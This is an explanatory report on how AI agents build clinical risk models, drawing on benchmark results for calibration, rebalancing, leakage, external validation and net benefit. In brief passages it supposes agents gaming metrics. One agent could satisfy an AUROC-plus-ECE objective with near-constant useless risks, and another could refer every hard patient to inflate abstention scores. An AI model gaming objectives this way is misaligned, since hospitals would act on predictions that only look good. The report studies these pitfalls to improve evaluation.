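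The task description called for the "probability of readmission within 30 days", but the only score it named was AUROC, and the format checker accepted any number from 0 to 1. Averaged ranks appeared in 20% of AIDE's valid runs, 18% of Codex's, 9% of Autoresearch's and 6% of AI Scientist v2's.

### Counting each death 49 times

The hospital's training set has 120 deaths and 5,880 survivors. Some modellers worry that a model will ignore such a small group, and it may seem to if it flags only patients whose predicted risk is above 50%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated an outcome that affects 1% of patients, and the typical model flagged nobody at the 50% cut-off. A common response is to give deaths and survivors equal total weight in training, which here means counting each death 49 times.

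Take 100 patients with a true risk of 10%. The ten deaths now count as 490 and the 90 survivors count as 90, so the model learns a risk of 490/580, or 84%. In general, if p is the true risk and w is the weight on deaths, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly predicts

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

and the inverse recovers the true risk:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

With w = 49, a true risk of 0.5% becomes a predicted risk of 20%, 2% becomes 50%, 10% becomes 84% and 20% becomes 92%. A higher true risk always gives a higher prediction, so the ranking and the AUROC do not change. The weighting adds ln 49 = 3.89 to the log-odds of every prediction, which gives a calibration intercept of −3.89 and a slope of 1.

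Training on equal numbers of deaths and survivors has the same effect. If the agent keeps all 120 deaths and a random 120 of the 5,880 survivors, each survivor has a 1 in 49 chance of being kept. Of the 100 patients at 10% risk, ten deaths and about 1.8 survivors remain, so 84% of the remaining patients died, as before. The error is harder to notice if the hospital gives the agent a table that already has equal numbers of each. Someone then has to tell the agent the true death rate, because the model will look well calibrated on a test set drawn from that table.

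Applied to the 2,000 test admissions, these mistakes give:

| Model | AUROC | Predicted deaths | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.83 | 40 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.50 | 40 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Deaths weighted 49 to 1 | 0.83 | 650 | 0.30 | 0.145 |
| Ranks as probabilities | 0.83 | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With a 10% threshold, the well-calibrated model would send 200 patients to monitored beds. The weighted model would send all 2,000.

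Resampling experiments have produced intercepts close to those given by the formula. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a 1% outcome, the formula gives an intercept of −ln 99 = −4.6 after the classes are balanced, and the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published clinical models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients in total. In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so the formula gives −ln 24 = −3.18. When the researchers duplicated the diabetes cases until the classes were equal, the intercept of a boosted-tree model fell from −0.20 to −3.27. Its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.162, while its AUROC stayed at 0.83.

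Weighting or duplicating the rarer cases barely affects some models. In Liu (2026), *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, class weights raised the average ECE of two kinds of tree model only from 0.052 to 0.058 on five public datasets. Andersen and colleagues' random forest for low blood sugar had a Brier score of 0.017 with duplication and 0.016 without it. This is probably because very flexible trees can separate the training cases almost completely, and extra weight on deaths doesn't change the prediction of a branch that contains only deaths or only survivors. Four of Liu's five datasets were also only mildly imbalanced, so the weights could not have caused a large shift in those.

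There is little sign in clinical data that rebalancing improves the ranking, which might have justified using it. Across Andersen and colleagues' models, the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. Discarding most of the readings that were not low raised the AUROC of the blood sugar model from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Liu found a small average gain in AUROC, from 0.850 to 0.867, with SMOTE, a method that creates extra cases by interpolating between similar real ones. The clinical results deserve more weight because they cover far more patients and more kinds of model. SMOTE can also worsen the ranking, and on the diabetes data it reduced the AUROC of one automated system from 0.84 to 0.73.

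A hospital that wants to flag more of the patients who die can lower the cut-off instead. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar sensitivity and specificity that way, without distorting the predicted risks.

Agents probably learned to rebalance from people. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none of its 71 empirical studies used a calibration measure to evaluate a method. An LLM trained on such papers would learn that rebalancing improves the reported scores, but not how it affects the predicted risks. In Auto-MD-bench, AI Scientist v2 rebalanced without correcting the result in 35% of its eligible runs, compared with 21% for AIDE, 13% for Autoresearch and 4% for Codex.

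### Recalibration

Recalibration changes the predicted risks but keeps their ranking the same or nearly the same. If the agent weighted the deaths by a known factor, the inverse formula can undo the effect without any new data. Someone should check the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio first, because if the weighting never affected the trees' predictions, the formula would turn a correct risk of 2% into 0.04%.

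The formula is also unsuitable for SMOTE, because the synthetic patients change the pattern of predictors among the deaths as well as the number of deaths. When Liu tried it on SMOTE models, the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic recalibration, which learns the correction from data, reduced the ECE to 0.026.

There are three common ways to learn a correction from data:

- Intercept recalibration adds one constant to every log-odds. It fixes risks that are too high or too low overall, including the shift from weighting.
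- Logistic recalibration, which is similar to Platt scaling, also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, so it can correct predictions that are too extreme.
- Isotonic recalibration fits a staircase that never goes down. It sorts patients by prediction and merges neighbouring groups wherever the death rate falls as the prediction rises. It then gives everyone in a group that group's death rate.

More flexible corrections need data on more deaths. With 40 deaths, the 95% margin of error on the intercept is about 0.33, so the corrected odds could be off by roughly a third. For the four-group model above, the margin on the slope would be about 0.23, so logistic recalibration is possible but rough. Isotonic regression on 40 deaths would produce a few wide steps whose heights depend heavily on chance. The hospital should probably correct only the intercept or use logistic recalibration.

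The correction must be fitted to patients the model did not learn from, because a flexible model predicts outcomes better for its own training patients than for new ones. Holding patients back for this leaves fewer to train the model, which can reduce its discrimination. When Liu reserved 30% of the training data for Platt scaling of the SMOTE models, the average ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.021, but AUROC also fell, from 0.867 to 0.848. Cross-validation can avoid most of this loss. The agent divides the 8,000 training and validation admissions into five parts, predicts each part with a model trained on the other four, and fits the correction to all 8,000 predictions. The data used to fit the correction then include 160 deaths, and the test set remains unused.

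In Auto-MD-bench, classification and sepsis runs that rebalanced the data and then recalibrated had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.008, compared with 0.160 for runs that rebalanced without recalibrating. Recalibration seems to be the main cause of this difference, because the gap is large and rebalancing mathematically shifts the predicted risks. However, the agents chose whether to recalibrate, so the runs may also differ in other ways.

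*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites 2025 simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always repair the damage from rebalancing. Models trained on the original data were at least as well calibrated as those trained on rebalanced data in every scenario. It is safer to train on the original data and recalibrate only if the O:E ratio or calibration slope shows a need.

### Telling the agent to calibrate

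Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a different objective would prevent these errors. On the diabetes readmission task, they ran each of the four agents three times with each of three objectives, keeping everything else the same, including the LLM (Qwen3.8 Flash) and the 12-hour limit. One of the 12 runs for each objective was invalid, which left 11 per objective.

| Objective in the task description | AUROC (mean ± SD) | ECE (mean ± SD) | Runs submitting ranks | Runs rebalancing without recalibration | Runs with an explicit calibration step |
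|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC | 0.676 ± 0.023 | 0.172 ± 0.211 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Minimise Brier score | 0.640 ± 0.107 | 0.061 ± 0.157 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Maximise AUROC and minimise ECE | 0.683 ± 0.016 | 0.016 ± 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Naming ECE cut the average calibration error by about 90% without visibly lowering AUROC. AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.683, but this is well within the spread between runs, so it isn't evidence that calibration improves the ranking. Most of the improvement came from agents that had been poorly calibrated. AIDE's mean ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.022 and Codex's from 0.133 to 0.005, while Autoresearch's was already 0.005.

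Optimizing the Brier score should have been enough to calibrate the predicted risks, since the score is better when the risks are correct. It was enough in nine of the 11 runs, which had a mean ECE of 0.005 and an AUROC of 0.688. The other two runs contained serious errors. One was the AIDE run that built features from patient identifiers missing from the test file. In the other, AI Scientist v2 used SMOTE without recalibration and ended with an AUROC of 0.404 and an ECE of 0.525.

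Some agents still made calibration errors when told to minimise ECE. One AIDE run fitted an isotonic correction and then checked it on the same predictions, so the agent had no independent evidence that it worked. The run's test ECE was 0.052. An AI Scientist v2 run had leaked the outcome into a predictor, and recalibrating on the leaked predictions left an ECE of 0.071. The simple baseline had an ECE of 0.008.

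The experiment used one large dataset, with nearly 9,000 readmissions in its training data. The hospital has only 160 deaths for training and validation combined, so an agent following the same instruction there could fit its correction largely to noise.

An agent could also satisfy the combined objective with useless predictions. It could move every predicted risk very close to 2% without changing how the patients rank. The AUROC would still be 0.83 and the ECE would be almost zero, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold. This doesn't seem to have happened in the experiment, at least with Codex and Autoresearch. Their Brier scores were 0.093, while predicting 11% for everyone would score about 0.098. Adding the Brier score to the objective would discourage such predictions.

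Changing the LLM may improve calibration as much as changing the instruction. With the original objectives on all 15 tasks, Codex had a mean ECE of 0.086 with Qwen3.8 Flash, 0.041 with gpt-6-luna and 0.029 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The result with Gemini is close to the baselines' 0.027, even though the original objectives didn't include calibration.

Xia and colleagues designed AutoHealth, their five-agent system, to optimize uncertainty estimation as well as accuracy. They compared it with Claude Code, which they told to choose a method for estimating uncertainty and report measures such as expected calibration error (ECE). AutoHealth had the lower ECE on six of the nine tasks scored that way. Its ECE was 0.009 on melanoma images, against 0.244 for Claude Code, but it did worse on heart recordings, with 0.097 against 0.023. These figures come from the best of three runs, and several are still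 high, including 0.190 for brain-wave patterns and 0.133 for a speech disorder.

AutoHealth's design may worsen the calibration of its predicted risks. Its data agent recommends ways of handling class imbalance, such as weighted losses, and the system used one in the published example on respiratory disease. The ECE on that task was 0.080.

One of AutoHealth's published results also shows why somebody should recompute these measures. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.793 and a Brier score of 0.036 for predicting who smokes. With a 50% cut-off, each misclassified person adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, so an error rate of 20.7% implies a Brier score of at least 0.052. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers used an unusual definition.

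The hypothetical hospital can do much of this checking without an LLM. A short program can add up the predicted risks for the sealed test set and compare the total with the 40 deaths. A total of 650 or 1,000 would immediately reveal the two most common errors. Chance could move the number of deaths by about 12 in either direction. The program would therefore catch a model that doubled every risk, but could easily miss one that raised every risk by a fifth.

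## Performance at other hospitals, in later years and in patient subgroups

The 2,000 test patients come from the same invented hospital and years as the training patients. A model without leakage can be well calibrated on these test patients and still perform badly at another hospital, or at the same hospital three years later.

### Different patients or different risks

Suppose two other hospitals, B and C, use the four-group model whose risks were exactly right at the invented hospital. Both have a death rate of 4%, twice the original rate, but for different reasons. Hospital B has a different mix of patients, or case mix. It admits nobody from the lowest-risk group and sends the sickest patients elsewhere. Hospital C has the same proportion of patients in each of the model's groups as the original hospital, but the death rate in every group is twice as high, perhaps because patients arrive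 later in their illness.

| | Invented hospital | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 0.5% | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 2% | 400 | 1,500 | 400 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 150 | 500 | 150 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 20% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Predicted deaths | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Actual deaths | 40 | 80 | 80 |
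| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

At hospital B, every predicted risk is correct, but the AUROC falls to 0.70 because the patients are more alike and harder to rank. The model needs no correction there, and no recalibration would raise the AUROC. At hospital C, the model ranks patients as well as before but predicts only half as many deaths as occur. If staff there offer a monitored bed at a predicted risk of 10%, patients don't get one until their actual risk is 20%. Adjusting the intercept would largely fix this.

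A hospital can't tell from its death rate alone which of these problems it has. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for studies that use data from several sites, notes that sites with very different outcome rates may also differ in case mix.

Differences between patients often explain only part of a model's drop in performance. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike than those in the development data.

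Calibration usually suffers more than ranking when a model is used in a new setting. Researchers tested one model of death from covid-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) in a new cohort could lie between 0.23 and 1.89, so it might predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one place and about half as many in another.

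### Measurements, changing practice and shortcuts

Hospitals and clinicians also record the same thing differently. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share who reported using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on which clinician examined them. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that such differences can substantially affect a model's performance in use. Predictions can get worse even when measurement becomes more careful, because the model learned from less careful measurements.

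Hospitals' testing habits also affect how well a model transfers. If one hospital orders a blood test for everyone and another orders it only for patients who worry the doctors, a missing result means something different at each. Zhou and colleagues found that agents gave the model indicators or counts of missing values in 58% to 89% of eligible runs, depending on the agent. This is legitimate and often helpful within one hospital, but it probably makes the model harder to transfer to another.

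Medical practice also changes over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, the death rate after such operations in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while EuroSCORE's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients were getting older, but surgery and anaesthesia were improving. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overprediction. Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals drifted in the same way over nine years, whether they were logistic regressions, random forests or neural networks.

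A model can also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the development data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A chest drain in an X-ray, for example, shows that a doctor has already treated a collapsed lung. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders were more common among fracture patients.

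A shortcut is different from the leaks that LeakBench checks for. The scanner's make is known when the model runs, so using it would pass a check on availability. A test on a random split would not expose the shortcut either, because the test patients went through the same scanners.

### Five ways to test a model

These designs run from the weakest to the strongest evidence for a hospital that wants to use a model:

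| Design | Test patients | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | same hospital, same years | whether the model overfitted its training patients | effects of a new place or time |
| Later period | same hospital, later years | whether the model survived recent changes | performance elsewhere |
| Leave one hospital out | each hospital in the dataset in turn | how much performance varies between hospitals | performance at hospitals unlike these |
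| Independent external validation | another hospital, with testers who did not build the model | whether the finished model works there | performance anywhere else |
| Local validation before use | recent patients at the hospital that will use it | whether the model works here and now | performance elsewhere or in later years |

With 12 hospitals, leaving out one hospital at a time means building 12 models, each on data from 11 hospitals and tested on the one left out. This tests the method of building the model more than the final model. It also gives a range of scores, which is more useful than an average to a hospital that wants to know how well the model might perform there. *Validation of prediction models* suggests that when two models perform about equally well overall, the one that is more stable across times and places is preferable.

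A single external validation is limited evidence that a model will perform well elsewhere. Some journals require one, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that this may encourage researchers to report only the setting where the model did well. They also see no scientific basis for calling a model validated because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8.

To validate the model locally, the hospital can run it for some months and store its predictions without showing them to staff. This also tests whether the live data feed works. However, the hospital may see too few deaths in that time. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome, which means 5,000 to 10,000 admissions at a death rate of 2%.

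### How agents' models did on new populations

Five of the 15 tasks in Auto-MD-bench use test patients from another cohort, another hospital or a later period. Each has a counterpart in which the training and test patients come from the same population. The first score in each table cell is for the same-population counterpart, and the second is for the new population. Concordance is a version of AUROC for the timing of events. The utility score rewards timely sepsis alarms and penalises false and missed ones.

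| New population | Measure | Simple baseline | AIDE | Codex | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer trial, after training on a Rotterdam cohort | concordance | 0.685 → 0.686 | 0.677 → 0.653 | 0.694 → 0.693 | 0.692 → 0.686 |
| Breast cancer diagnosed in later years | concordance | 0.865 → 0.862 | 0.749 → 0.865 | 0.862 → 0.872 | 0.870 → 0.868 |
| Intensive care at new hospitals | AUROC | 0.871 → 0.868 | 0.877 → 0.874 | 0.877 → 0.875 | 0.874 → 0.875 |
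| Sepsis alarms at a new hospital | utility | 0.381 → 0.199 | 0.415 → 0.168 | 0.446 → 0.231 | 0.440 → 0.268 |
| The same, with 500 labelled local patients | utility | 0.381 → 0.248 | 0.415 → 0.217 | 0.446 → 0.299 | 0.440 → 0.253 |

Codex beat the simple baseline on all five new populations. Autoresearch beat it on four and matched it on the fifth. Both kept about the same share of their scores as the baseline did, so their models transferred about as well as an untuned one. AIDE and AI Scientist v2 kept about 8 and 9 percentage points less than the baseline on average, respectively, though AI Scientist v2 had only one valid run on three of the five tasks.

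The intensive care models' performance barely changed at new hospitals, while the sepsis models lost about half their utility. One likely reason is that the intensive care models were trained on patients from many hospitals and the sepsis models on patients from just one. The sepsis comparison may also exaggerate the loss, because the original task tests on patients from both hospitals and the new-hospital task tests only on patients from the second, whose outcomes may be harder for any model to predict. The two intensive care tasks use the same test patients, so differences between patients can't affect that comparison.

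On the Rotterdam task and the two new-hospital sepsis tasks, 89% of Codex and Autoresearch runs prepared for the new population by imitating it when choosing a model or threshold, for example by splitting the training data by hospital unit. AIDE did so in 33% of its runs and AI Scientist v2 in 40%. This may partly explain why Codex and Autoresearch performed better, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it separately.

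The baselines stayed about as well calibrated as before, with an ECE between 0.007 and 0.039 on the five new populations. On the same tasks, ECE averaged 0.125 for Codex and 0.057 for Autoresearch. Most of that error probably comes from the agents submitting ranks and not correcting for weighting, since the same agents made similar errors when the population did not change. ECE also tends to be low when the outcome is rare, so the baselines' results are only mildly reassuring.

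### Subgroups within one hospital

A model's performance can also vary between groups of patients in the same hospital. On the four Auto-MD-bench tasks that involve predicting death after intensive care, AUROC was lowest for the oldest third of patients in every valid run. The average gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.065 to 0.084, similar to the gap for the baselines. On a national health survey, the score was lowest for the youngest group in most runs, and the gap was 0.158 for the agents and 0.222 for the baseline.

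Differences between men and women were small, at most 0.012 on the intensive care tasks. Differences by race and ethnicity are harder to interpret. On the diabetes readmission task, the agents' average gap was 0.100, but their lowest-scoring group usually differed from the baseline's, which suggests that chance in small groups explains part of the gap.

Agents rarely looked for any of this. They checked performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid runs.

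A model can have a lower AUROC in older patients even if their predicted risks are correct. Nearly all older patients in intensive care are at considerable risk, so they may be hard to rank for the same reason as the patients at hospital B. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports the same pattern by ward, with a sepsis model's AUROC at 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital needs to check calibration within each group to find out whether the risks are wrong, but the subgroup results for the agents cover only ranking.

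The practical harm can be large either way. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. Among patients without sepsis, about 32% of those over 69 triggered an alarm at one threshold, compared with 1% of those under 34.

The hypothetical hospital would struggle to measure such gaps in performance. If ten of the 500 test patients in a subgroup died, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.17.

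### Twelve hospitals, one score

In Bao and colleagues' study of 12 Chinese hospitals, the pooled AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.925, but the AUROC at the worst hospital was 0.866, which was 0.11 below the best. A pooled AUROC also compares patients from different hospitals. If one hospital has a much higher death rate, a model can score better by ranking all its patients above those at other hospitals, which doesn't help a doctor judge which of two patients on the same ward is at higher risk.

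Pooling can also make a result look too precise. On LeakBench's synthetic data, resampling patients gave an interval from 0.748 to 0.777. Resampling whole hospitals gave an interval for the average hospital from 0.718 to 0.820, more than three times as wide. LeakBench's verifier therefore rejects a submission that reports only a pooled score. It requires the agent to evaluate by hospital but sets no minimum score.

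The researchers also asked whether a hospital could spot in advance the patients for whom a model will fail. One possible sign is a diagnosis code that never appeared in the training data. The evidence on this is mixed:

- In the synthetic data, two models had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.49 among patients with unseen codes. This was bound to happen, because the researchers had generated those patients' outcomes independently of the predictors.
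- In the real data, they left out each of the 12 hospitals in turn. The AUROC among patients with unseen codes was between 0.84 and 0.96, and it did not collapse at any hospital.
- In a separate study of readmissions, the same group found an AUROC of 0.478 among 4,617 admissions with one particular code, at a hospital where the overall AUROC was 0.889.

An unseen code is therefore a reason to check a group of patients, and weak evidence that the model fails for them.

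A model can also abstain, referring patients to a doctor when it has no basis for a prediction. On the synthetic data, abstaining on unseen codes withheld 16.8% of predictions and raised the AUROC among the remaining patients from 0.74 to 0.76. An agent could exploit this rule by referring every difficult patient, so LeakBench credits abstention only if the model still covers at least 80% of patients.

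At the real hospitals, the same rule would have withheld about a quarter of predictions, and coverage at individual hospitals ranged from 63% to 86%. In the invented hospital, withholding a quarter would leave 500 patients in the test set without a predicted risk. If they died at the average rate, they would account for ten of the 40 deaths. This is a serious drawback because the model might have ranked those patients well.

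### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared Epic's published figures with independent tests. Together with three evaluations of the second version, they give this history:

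| Test | Version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, three sites | 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Nine hospitals in one network, 2023 | 1 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Epic, three sites | 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2, adapted to each site | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2, retrained locally | 0.89 |
| Tufts Medicine, 2026 | 2, not adapted | 0.86 by hospital stay, 0.62 by prediction |

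The 2021 test covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged about 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The definition also affected results at Mass General Brigham, where one model's AUROC on one set of patients was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used.

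The nine-hospital study is stronger evidence that the model's performance depended on the hospital, because all nine belonged to one network. The AUROC was lowest (0.54 and 0.56) in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest (0.72) in two where 4% to 5% did. That fits the case mix explanation, although the hospitals in between don't follow the pattern closely. Epic's other models varied in how close their performance came to the results of Epic's own tests. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for its index of patient deterioration, compared with 0.80 in Epic's tests, and 0.76 for its end-of-life index, compared with 0.89.

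Version 2, released in 2022, is a boosted-tree model that hospitals can adapt to their own data. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site.

Their results also show why a hospital can't copy another's alarm threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory.

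The two Tufts figures come from the same patients. The analysis by stay used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score during the whole stay for everyone else. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's performance, because false alarms more than eight hours before onset are not counted. Patients without sepsis also typically went home within about five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. In the other analysis, the researchers checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one.

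Other teams got much higher AUROCs for single predictions, including 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Local retraining may explain the difference, but so may the method of calculation. The Tufts researchers calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which excludes any gain from the fact that most sepsis begins early in a stay.

### Can hospitals retrain instead?

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so each test measures performance in one place and one period. Even good results from dozens of varied hospitals would not guarantee good results at the next one. Using the model can also make it inaccurate, because if staff respond to a high predicted risk and save the patient, the outcome no longer matches the prediction. Van Calster and colleagues recommend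 testing a model locally before use, then monitoring and updating it.

If an AI agent can build a model in 12 hours, each hospital could have its own and replace it every year. Whether a model works at other hospitals would then matter much less.

Some evidence supports this. At Mass General Brigham, the retrained sepsis model did slightly better than Epic's model had at its original sites, and the researchers suggest that local training may be the reason. In Auto-MD-bench, adding 500 labelled patients from the new hospital recovered about a quarter of the utility the baseline had lost and a third of what Codex had lost. Autoresearch did not improve, though its scores varied a lot between runs.

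But the benefit of retraining is hard to isolate, because version 2 of the Epic model also uses a different algorithm and different predictors, and Wong and colleagues had no unadapted version for comparison. At Tufts, the unadapted version had an AUROC of 0.86 measured per hospital stay, within the range of the adapted versions.

Mass General Brigham retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters, far more than most hospitals could use, but it was still poorly calibrated. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

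The strongest objection to retraining is that the old test results don't apply to the new model. An agent can build a model with little effort, but testing it still requires records of patients who died. The hypothetical hospital would have to set aside 5,000 admissions, half of its records, to test one model on 100 deaths. If it retrained every year, it might never have enough new deaths to tell whether the latest version was better than the previous one.

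Updating an existing model is often enough to correct drift. A hospital could have detected EuroSCORE's drift by comparing predicted and actual deaths each year. Adjusting the intercept would have corrected most of it, and this requires data on far fewer deaths than building a new model.

Retraining a model on local data doesn't remove shortcuts. If an agent retrains a model on a hospital's X-rays, the model can base its predictions on whether an image came from the emergency department's scanner. It will then perform well in local tests until the hospital replaces that scanner.

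## Whether predictions improve decisions and outcomes

Even a model that predicts well at the hospital using it can help patients only if staff treat some of them differently because of it. In the invented hospital, staff use the model to help decide who gets a bed with continuous monitoring. The hospital therefore needs a threshold, the predicted risk at which it offers a patient one of these beds.

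### What a threshold implies

Choosing a threshold means judging how bad it is to miss a patient who will die, compared with monitoring one who would have been fine. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who would otherwise die, and H the harm of acting on one who would have survived anyway. At a risk of p, acting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold p_t, so

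B / H = (1 − p_t) / p_t

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. For him, a missed cancer is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a hospital that used this threshold to assign monitored beds would accept up to 19 unneeded beds to give one to a patient who would otherwise die.

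The right threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. If a monitored bed saves only one in ten of the patients who would otherwise die, 19 unneeded beds for each such patient means 190 for each life saved. The table of admissions doesn't show how many unneeded beds are acceptable per life saved or how much a bed improves survival, so clinicians have to supply both. An agent that picks the threshold with the highest accuracy treats a missed death and an unneeded bed as equally bad.

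### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same ratio to combine correct flags and false alarms into one number:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

TP is the number of flagged patients who die, FP is the number of flagged patients who survive, and n is the total number of patients.

Suppose the hospital's model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at a 5% threshold. Among 10,000 admissions, it would flag 120 of the 200 patients who die and 980 of the 9,800 who survive, or 1,100 in total.

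| Strategy | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 0.0120 − 0.0980 × 0.05/0.95 | 0.0068 |
| Monitor everyone | 0.0200 − 0.9800 × 0.05/0.95 | −0.032 |
| Monitor nobody | 0 − 0 | 0 |

The model's net benefit of 0.0068 is equivalent to correctly flagging 68 patients in 10,000 with no false alarms. A perfect model would score 0.02. In a test set with only 40 deaths, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.005, so the hospital could only just distinguish using the model from monitoring nobody.

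A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. For the well-calibrated four-group model from the discussion of calibration, it would pass through these points:

| Threshold | Unneeded beds accepted per useful one | Model | Monitor everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.008 | −0.032 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.003 | −0.089 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | −0.225 |

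At a threshold of 1%, monitoring everyone is nearly as good as using the model. At 20%, the model is no better than monitoring nobody, because it gives no patient a risk above 20%. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling the threshold axis "preference", since people differ in how many false alarms they would accept. They consider a model suitable for use if it has the highest net benefit across a range of preferences.

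Unlike AUROC, net benefit depends on calibration. If the agent had counted each death 49 times in training without correcting the predicted risks, the model would flag everyone at a 5% threshold and have a net benefit of −0.032.

### A leaking model can pass this check too

A model passes LeakBench's net-benefit check if it beats both treating everyone and treating nobody at every threshold from 2% to 10%. On the synthetic data, Bao and colleagues found that two simple pipelines with leaking predictors passed this check, although both failed the checks on leakage, calibration and evaluation by hospital.

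On real data, the researchers calculated the net benefit of a leaking model, then refitted it without the leaking predictors. At a 5% threshold, the results were:

| Dataset | Died in hospital | With leakage | Without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 2.0% | 0.0138 | 0.0085 |
| 12 Chinese hospitals | 0.52% | 0.0024 | 0.0013 |

Leakage accounted for 38% of the apparent net benefit in MIMIC-IV and almost half in the Chinese hospitals. Neither net benefit nor a score on a sealed test set can reveal leakage by itself, so a hospital should remove leaking predictors before calculating net benefit.

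In the Chinese hospitals, at its weakest threshold, the model without leakage had a net benefit only about 0.0006 higher than the better of the two default strategies, equivalent to six correct flags per 10,000 admissions. Deaths are so rare there that even a perfect model would have a net benefit of only 0.0052. The estimates are also less certain than the intervals from resampling patients suggest. For the leaking model at the 5% threshold, the interval ran from 0.0022 to 0.0026 when the researchers resampled patients, but from 0.0013 to 0.0035 when they resampled whole hospitals. Bao and colleagues say that these retrospective results do not establish clinical usefulness. They also chose the 2% to 10% threshold range themselves and acknowledge that clinicians might choose a different one.

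### Alerts that nobody acts on

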